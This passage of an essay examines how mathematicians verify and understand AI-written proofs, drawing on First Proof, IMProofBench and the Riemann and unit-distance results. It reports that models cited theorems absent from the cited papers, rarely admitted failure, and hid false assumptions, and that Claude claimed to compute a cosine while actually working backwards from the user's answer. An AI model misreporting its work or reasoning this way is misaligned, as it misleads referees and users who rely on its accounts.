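| Momus (Princeton) | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 0 | 9 |

(A technical fault left ProofCouncil with nine solutions.)

Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. In the others, referees often found the routine parts worked out in meticulous detail and the hardest step missing. In its place was an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that did not contain the result. On one geometry problem, ChatGPT quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it was supposed to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem, but that paper contains no such theorem.

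Other mistakes were harder to see. On a problem about an equation with random noise, ChatGPT cited a result as if it held everywhere, when it holds only "almost everywhere", meaning with negligible exceptions. Ruling out those exceptions was the main difficulty of the problem. Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. Moskowitz reports that even some correct proofs were so strange or clunky that mathematicians needed hours to decipher them.

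The third round, in October, introduced negative marks, so submitting nothing scored better than submitting a wrong proof. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems and an updated ProofCouncil solved nine. But a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative average marks for exposition. Some of its correct proofs must therefore have been badly written, so bad writing is not a reliable sign of bad mathematics either.

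### How rarely models admit failure

Referees could save a lot of time if models flagged the problems they couldn't solve, but models seldom did so in 2025. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for competition problems and 13 judges marked right or wrong. Of the more than 1,700 wrong solutions, only 114 stated that the problem was unsolved, and OpenAI's o3 wrote all but five of those.

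A correct final answer did not reliably mean that the proof was valid. On problems with a numerical or similar answer, also requiring a valid proof lowered o3's score by almost 30%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's by only 8%.

*IMProofBench* (Schmitt, Bérczi and colleagues, 2025) found the same reluctance on harder material. Its 77 problems were written by research mathematicians, who also grade the proofs. In the updated results, GPT-5.4 did best, with complete solutions to an estimated 49% of the problems. The models almost always claimed an answer, even to open research questions. A wrong solution often contained just one false claim or unjustified assumption that made the problem much easier, sometimes presented as a "well-known result". Schmitt and colleagues found no evidence that the models had detected these mistakes, but the reasoning traces were often unavailable to them.

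More recent systems seem somewhat better. According to the published summaries, at least five of the 22 solutions that did not pass in First Proof's second round included an acknowledgement that they were incomplete. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that Anthropic's system, Siege, declined to answer five of the ten problems in the third round. Three of the five proofs it submitted were correct. That is no better than GPT-6 Astra's seven out of ten, so abstaining on some problems did not make Siege's remaining proofs safe to trust.

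### When several models agree

A referee might ask several models to check a proof and trust it if they all approve. Their agreement is weaker evidence if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each of three models accepts 15% of wrong proofs. All three will accept about 0.3% of wrong proofs if their mistakes are independent, but 15% if the same errors always fool all of them.

Real models are somewhere in between. Schmitt and colleagues saw different models independently arrive at the same flawed shortcut, which can give a user "a false sense of consensus". Something similar seems to have happened in First Proof's second round, on a problem about weighted sums of random variables. ChatGPT and the UCLA system both relied on a comparison between such sums and simpler ones, and on an estimate for the simpler ones. Both cited sources for these claims, but the referees could not find them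 there. The two systems used the same underlying model, which may be why their proofs failed in the same way.

*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) makes it possible to estimate the size of the effect. Three inexpensive models judged 435 AI-written proofs that experts had already graded. Converted from percentages to counts, the results are:

| Rule for accepting a proof | Proofs accepted | Of these, rejected by experts | Good proofs missed, out of 94 |
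|---|---|---|---|
| At least two of the three models approve | 98 | 21 | 17 |
| All three approve | 62 | 7 | 39 |

Requiring all three models to agree roughly halved the share of accepted proofs that were wrong, from 21% to 11%. But the models made seven unanimous mistakes, whereas 21 wrong majority decisions would imply only about one if their mistakes had been independent.

Asking a model to check its own proof is a particularly weak test. Dekoninck and colleagues compared four models as judges, and three were less accurate when assessing their own proofs than when assessing those of the other models.

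### What open weights would add

First Proof measured the error rates of closed models from their outputs alone. Open weights would let researchers run a much larger test on a fixed version of a model. This would be useful because First Proof had only ten problems, and seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 35% and 93%.

To estimate the rate to within five percentage points, researchers would need about 320 problems and people to grade the answers. First Proof's 30 referees spent two days grading 39 solutions, or about one and a half person-days per solution. At that pace, grading 320 solutions would take almost 500 person-days, and having the weights would not make it any faster.

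The resulting error rate would apply only to similar problems. GPT-6 Astra did far worse on Adamczewski and Bloom's open Erdős conjectures than on the problems in First Proof's third round, which had known solutions of at most 12 pages. Researchers also cannot assume that an open model's error rate applies to a closed one. A system built on the open-weight Kimi K3 solved none of the ten third-round problems.

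Anyone with an open model can also have it check the same proof many times, as DeepSeekMath-V2 does and as *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes for the model Nemotron. This should catch occasional slips, but a model that has learned a concept incorrectly may make the same mistake every time.

An explanation of the model could in principle identify which step the model guessed, which an error rate cannot do. Lindsey and colleagues managed this for a small calculation. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a result that depended on the cosine of a large number, and included in the prompt an answer that the user claimed to have worked out by hand. Claude wrote as if it had computed the cosine, but the attribution graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer.

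A referee would find the same warning useful next to the words "by standard arguments", but attribution graphs cannot yet provide it for a research-level proof.

Even a perfect warning that the model was guessing would not settle whether the step was wrong. In First Proof's second round, ProofCouncil described a fact as known when it was not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true but would take substantial work to prove. A model can also reach a false conclusion through sincere but faulty reasoning, in which case there is no guess to detect.

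### Whether reading the text is enough

People with enough time and expertise can verify an informal proof without an explanation of the model that wrote it, just as they can with a formal one. They check whether each step follows, which does not depend on who wrote it. First Proof's referees reached their verdicts without examining any model's internals or knowing which system they were grading.

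The reply is incomplete because referees do not have enough time. If each of the 216 problems without a complete Lean proof took as long to check as a First Proof solution, the work would take specialists in many fields over 300 working days in total. First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages, and research papers are often much longer.

A referee who cannot check every step of a proof has to choose which ones to check. Suppose a proof has 40 steps, one of which is wrong, and the referee has time to examine ten. If they choose at random, they have a 25% chance of finding the mistake. If they know from experience which ten steps contain 90% of the mistakes in proofs of this kind, their chance is 90%. They gain that experience by learning how such authors go wrong, so a model's unfamiliar mistakes matter even to a referee who judges only the text.

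Mathematicians can gain this experience from the models' outputs. First Proof's results give them reason to look up every important citation and to distrust any hard step that a model calls standard. Litt's example of mistakes hidden in long calculations suggests that these habits will miss some errors. The habits may also go out of date quickly, since First Proof found that the leading models cited the literature substantially better in October than in June.

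AI can help with the reading too. Dekoninck and colleagues gave their judges a list of possible problems in each proof, which OpenAI's o4-mini had written without giving a verdict, and the judges reported that they found errors faster and more accurately. Many mathematicians now run their own drafts through a model before posting them. Tim Gehrunger's *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) compares counterexamples found in preprints from before August 2026 with those from August and September. The share of papers with a central claim that needed reworking fell from 5.95% of 656 papers to 1.46% of 137. The second figure represents only two papers. Also, if models tend to miss the same mistakes, an AI search would find few of the errors left in a draft that another model had already screened.

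## Understanding a theorem without understanding the machine

A mathematician who accepts that a theorem is true may still want to know what makes it true, which is a separate question from how the model found a proof. The T-shaped tiles cannot cover the board because each would cover an odd number of black squares, and 25 odd numbers cannot add up to 50. That explanation would be the same whether an agent thought of the chessboard coloring after a million failures or copied it from a puzzle book.

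Explaining the model's weights would show only how the model found a proof. Mathematicians have already understood why some machine-proved theorems are true without such an explanation.

### Whether a proof has to be intelligible

De Toffoli and Duede deny that the Lean archive for the Riemann hypothesis is a proof. Proofs, as mathematicians have traditionally used them, are intelligible and shareable, so people can grasp their ideas, discuss them and build on them. A proof also gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anybody's word. Mathematicians routinely trust one another's results, but in principle any of them could check the argument alone.

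Ordinary proofs are usually said to be reliable because someone could turn each of them into a formal proof. Many people therefore treat formal proof as the ideal. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that the sheer number of AI formalisations may lead mathematicians to rethink what they want from a proof and choose a different ideal.

De Toffoli and Duede's view is about what the word "proof" should mean, and it gives no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis. It is also compatible with Duede and Davey's claim that a proof checker can give people knowledge of a theorem whose proof they cannot follow, because someone can have that knowledge without having a proof in De Toffoli and Duede's sense.

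Tymoczko raised a related worry about the four colour theorem when he asked whether an argument that no mathematician had surveyed in full was still a proof. As Gamburd recounts, Haken, who proved the theorem with Appel, had already told a congress in Helsinki that the proof was the sequence of elementary logical steps, while the demonstration was what a person reads. He said the computer could print the steps on perhaps 30,000 pages, "but who wanted to see it?"

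Tymoczko was concerned with people's grounds for believing a theorem, while William Thurston, a Fields medallist, was more concerned with what mathematics is for. In 1993, Jaffe and Quinn proposed that mathematicians clearly label speculative results to distinguish them from rigorous ones. According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Thurston replied that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that the reliability of their work does not come mainly from formal checking. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis quotes Thurston's later remark that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Thurston thought even Fermat's Last Theorem mattered mostly for the mathematics people developed in response to it.

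A third argument concerns what readers do with a proof. In 1979, the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that people come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, doubting, simplifying, teaching and using it. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, apply this argument to OpenAI's October release. They write that a checker's verdict conveys a single bit of information and that a machine's unreadable output "fails to function as a proof at all".

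Their best example is Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, *V* − *E* + *F* = 2, where *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians argued over such cases for about a century before settling which solids the theorem should cover. A proof checker could have caught a false step in Euler's argument, but it would not have produced the better definition of those solids.

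DeMillo and Lipton are less convincing when they claim that anyone who accepts a Lean proof must trust the reasoning of the model that wrote it, because Lean's kernel checks the proof whatever its source. They have better evidence against the checkers themselves. In what Terence Tao called the "summer of Lean soundness bugs", Lean accepted invalid AI-written proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number *x* with 3*x* + 1. Nanoda, an independent checker, missed the errors too.

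That is a good reason to want people to understand important proofs, because someone who sees why a theorem is true does not depend entirely on software. Explaining the model would not have fixed either checker, so the same reason does not apply to understanding the model.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) defends a strong version of the 1979 argument, in which readers make a proof trustworthy and an unreadable proof is not trustworthy at all. The reception of the Riemann proof counts against this. Mathematicians accepted the result within days because many people had checked it. This process was social, but those people tested the software and the statement rather than following the argument. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* similarly concludes that DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis were right that acceptance is social but wrong about where the process would lead.

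### How much of a proof people have followed

Gamburd ranks proofs on a "staircase" by how much of each a person has followed. The bottom step is a proof that someone has understood in full, and the top step is a certificate that nobody has followed.

| Proof | What machines did | What people had followed |
|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem, 1976 | Checked nearly 2,000 configurations | The strategy and the reduction to those cases |
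| Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, formally verified in 2014 | Also checked the proof formally | The strategy, which one person could explain to another |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's work on fluids, August 2026 | Assisted with the research | The main ideas, which Buckmaster explained to Tao by telephone in half an hour |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, September 2026 | Assembled the strategy from earlier human work and wrote the proof | Not the whole text, as far as anyone had said by then |
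| A future proof too long or strange to read in a lifetime | Everything | Only the checker's verdict |

The important difference for Gamburd is between the last two rows. Mathematicians constantly rely on proofs they have not read, which Gamburd compares to holding a promissory note that anyone with the right training could redeem. They would have to take an unreadable proof on faith, however. For Gamburd, the turning point comes when people accept such a proof, by publishing it, awarding it a prize and building on it, even though nobody understands it.

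Gamburd calls a result like this "doubly opaque", because nobody has read the proof and nobody can read the model that produced it. But readers can come to understand the proof without understanding the model.

### How nine mathematicians explained a disproof

The best-documented example is the disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture. Alon and colleagues reworked the model's argument into a few pages that require only a first or second graduate course in algebraic number theory. Its main idea starts from Erdős's own construction.

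Erdős used a square grid. Each grid point (*a*, *b*) corresponds to a complex number *a* + *bi*, and a circle of radius √*m* around it passes through many other grid points if *m* is a sum of two squares in many ways. There are 8 such points for *m* = 5, 16 for *m* = 5 × 13, and 32 for *m* = 5 × 13 × 17. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √*m* makes all those distances 1. Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours, but it is larger than the last and requires a larger grid, so Erdős's exponent falls back towards 1 as the number of points grows.

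OpenAI's model kept the primes fixed and changed the number system. The simplified version uses the prime 101, which factors into two pieces, 10 + *i* and 10 − *i*, in Erdős's grid, but into more and more pieces in a suitable sequence of larger number systems. Combining the pieces in different ways gives more and more numbers of size 1, and adding any of these to a point moves it exactly one unit. Every piece comes from the same prime, so adding pieces never requires a larger prime, and the gain keeps pace with the number of points. The class field towers keep other quantities that would offset the gain from growing too fast.

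The model's version used many primes at once. After reading it, Will Sawin realised that one prime was enough. Alon and colleagues work out an example with an exponent of about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is barely above 1 but still disproves the conjecture. Sawin then raised the exponent to 1.014114, according to Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026).

Sawin also explained why people had missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one other number system and take more and more points from it. Every choice gives the same bound as the grid, apart from minor terms, so people had no reason to try a sequence of systems. He then tried to extend the new method to the unit-distance problem in three dimensions and to another related problem, and found serious obstacles in both. People who can shorten a proof, strengthen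 its result and say where its method stops working have understood it by any ordinary standard.

Thomas Bloom asked whether the disproof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". The disproof showed that number theory has much more to contribute to such questions than they had suspected, but it introduced no powerful new geometric tools, which he thinks a proof of the conjecture would probably have needed. The disappointment therefore comes from the answer being a counterexample, and a human's counterexample would have caused it too.

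Alon and colleagues wrote all this without examining the model's internals. They had seen its reasoning trace, so this is not a perfectly clean test, but their explanation of the theorem does not depend on the trace. They remained unclear about why the model preferred powers of 3 to powers of 2. That is a question about the model, and since either choice works, answering it would not improve anyone's understanding of unit distances.

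*Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a second AI system's run on the same problem, using Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access, after OpenAI's announcement. The system produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. OpenAI's model had found its argument in one attempt, while this system took 15 rounds, carrying failed attempts and objections forward from round to round. The construction works for the same reason in both cases, although a full account of how each system found it would have to describe two very different searches.

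### Proofs that took more explaining

Quanta Magazine describes how mathematicians simplified OpenAI's proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. Ben Green of the University of Oxford used conversations with GPT-6 Astra to obtain a version that Tao called "particularly elegant". Green wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Others used Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to simplify Green's version further. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, wrote the three-page version. He said the proof became shorter because he was trying to use more elementary mathematics.

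These mathematicians relied heavily on AI to work on the proof. They needed access to capable models but did not need to know what the weights were doing.

A proof can also be short, public and easy to check without being illuminating. Chuma and colleagues quote the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson's summary of this general problem, that "every AI-generated proof is born an unsolved exposition problem". They describe a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found with the Fable model and announced in July 2026. The conjecture states that if a map given by polynomials can be undone near every point, another polynomial map undoes it everywhere. A brief calculation confirms the counterexample, but Tao thought it looked like a "massive miracle" and wrote a "digestion" of it.

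The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has been the hardest to explain. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying in the days after the proof's release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Some of the difficulty was unnecessary. Landymore reports that Alpöge had deliberately made the Lean proof long, partly as a joke, and suspected that most of it was not needed.

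That suspicion was correct. On 25 November, five days after the release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, several colleagues and Claude published a version with 76,000 lines of Lean instead of 17.4 million. They also produced a more readable one of about 300,000 lines. These figures come from a Czech news report by miho, *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*. It also describes how Michael Rubinstein set out the basic argument in 15 steps, which connect the primes with elliptic curves and theta functions.

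One of the central ideas in the Riemann proof is a conflict between divisibility and size. For example, a whole number divisible by 1,000 is either 0 or at least 1,000 in absolute value, so showing that its absolute value is less than 1,000 proves that it is 0. The proof constructs objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large, and this leads to estimates involving the exponent ½, the real part that the hypothesis assigns to the zeros.

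Two much longer prose reconstructions, of 1,155 and 1,687 pages, let readers follow the argument step by step. AI did much of the work on both, and as of about 1 December no one had completed an independent human review of either. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre that day for a talk about the proof.

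Mathematicians do not yet understand this proof as well as they understand the unit-distance disproof. But its length and the variety of mathematics in it were what held them back, and progress since has come from rewriting it. The proof also complicates Gamburd's distinction. The first version looked like the unreadable proof at the top of the staircase, but within a week there was another version less than half a per cent as long. A theorem with an unreadable proof may also have a readable one, although there is no guarantee that every theorem does.

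### The comparison with human discovery

Nobody can explain how a mathematician's insight arises, and no journal asks for an explanation. Bessis recalls Jean-Pierre Serre's remark that his revolutionary paper of about 100 pages needed no thinking, because the typewriter seemed to produce it by itself. Bessis's own best theorem "crystallized one bright morning" before a conference talk. Readers can understand Serre's paper without knowing what happened in his brain, so it seems unfair to demand that OpenAI or Anthropic explain what happens inside their models.

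People who think the cases differ can point to what human authors do after the discovery, such as answering questions. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI developers to choose one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can explain it and take questions. According to Chuma and colleagues, Tao has observed that people who get results by prompting a model often can't explain them, answer questions about them, or give talks on them. Fewer seminars and collaborations follow, and few newcomers join the field.

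A model can answer some of those questions itself. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who wrote another of the simplified Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks an AI system for the big picture, tries to fill in the details, and asks it again when he gets stuck. He compares this to asking a human author to explain a paper. The method works because Kerr can check the answers against the mathematics.

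He could not check a model's answer to "How did you think of that?" in the same way. Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a good reason for caution. But human memories of discovery are also unreliable. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11, and warns that he reconstructed the story from a few traces of memory.

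Mathematicians also have similar training, so they know what their colleagues will find natural or surprising. Models have learned from much of the same literature, and Arul Shankar called the unit-distance argument "a very 'human' proof". But models do not have the same limits as mathematicians. Jacob Tsimerman suggested that AI systems may have an advantage because they can explore complicated constructions for longer without getting overwhelmed.

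Because of those limits, a person can finish a long proof only by organising it into ideas they can remember, so the result makes sense to at least its author. Bessis quotes Daniel Litt's complaint that the main ideas in AI solutions from the first round of First Proof were "often completely unclear". Human authors often invented terms and objects to capture what they were doing, while the models "usually just plow ahead". This difference is visible in the text, so a developer could reward clearer writing, or an editor could supply the missing concepts, without explaining the weights.

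Teaching is the hardest thing to replace, because a mathematician who solves a problem can show students how to approach the next one. *Re* (Borretti, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of the Riemann proof. Alpöge writes that he wanted to combine two ideas that worked in a simpler setting, and that he steered Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. For the last stretch, he writes that Claude "flew, and danced, and sparkled". A student could learn something from the account of Alpöge's part, but not from that description of Claude's.

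The model's opacity does limit what mathematicians can learn from it. If researchers could extract the strategy a model uses to choose between approaches, mathematicians might learn a method for many problems instead of one proof. A record of the model's run would preserve some of this strategy. Tao made a similar argument about the failed attempts that published proofs leave out.

Mathematicians can also work out how someone could have found a proof, even if the model found it differently. In Alon and colleagues' paper, Gowers proposes measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the hints take *k* bits and the reconstruction takes time *t*, the measure is roughly 2*ᵏ* + *t*, because an expert without the hints could try every sequence of *k* bits.

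For the unit-distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. This hint takes only one bit to state, but Gowers thinks it should count for more because almost everyone believed the conjecture. The expert would then need a nudge to generalise Erdős's grid, and perhaps a suggestion to try number systems of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the disproof could have found a counterexample with similar effort, but had no particular reason to look for one. A short list of hints like these could be more useful to someone hoping to solve the next problem than a complete description of the network's activity.

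### Solving problems and understanding them

How much is missing from an unexplained proof depends partly on what a mathematician wants. The Fields medallists' letter described solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Gowers agreed with much of the letter but declined to sign it, mainly because he did not fully share this view. He sees a spectrum from mathematicians who mainly want to solve problems, and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who mainly want understanding and value problems because they lead to it. He considers both attitudes legitimate and did not want to suggest that a large fraction of mathematicians, including himself, had the wrong temperament.

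Someone at the problem-solving end could therefore welcome the Riemann proof before anyone had explained it. De Toffoli and Duede's judgement that it is an "empty triumph" would mainly persuade people nearer the other end. But the two groups would still largely agree on what to do next, since a proof that people understand is also more useful for solving other problems.

Gowers accepts the letter's point that people learn from working on a problem even if they fail. His failed childhood attempt on Fermat's Last Theorem led him to take differences between successive cubes, then differences between those differences. He discovered a pattern that helped him understand polynomials when he met them later. A clear explanation of somebody else's proof, or of a model's weights, would not have given him that experience.

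Tao proposes changing what mathematicians reward. In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, which McBurnett quotes, he argued for less emphasis on being first to solve a problem and more on "proof digestion", which includes exposition and refereeing. The last stage of digestion is to give a result "its right proof rather than its first proof".
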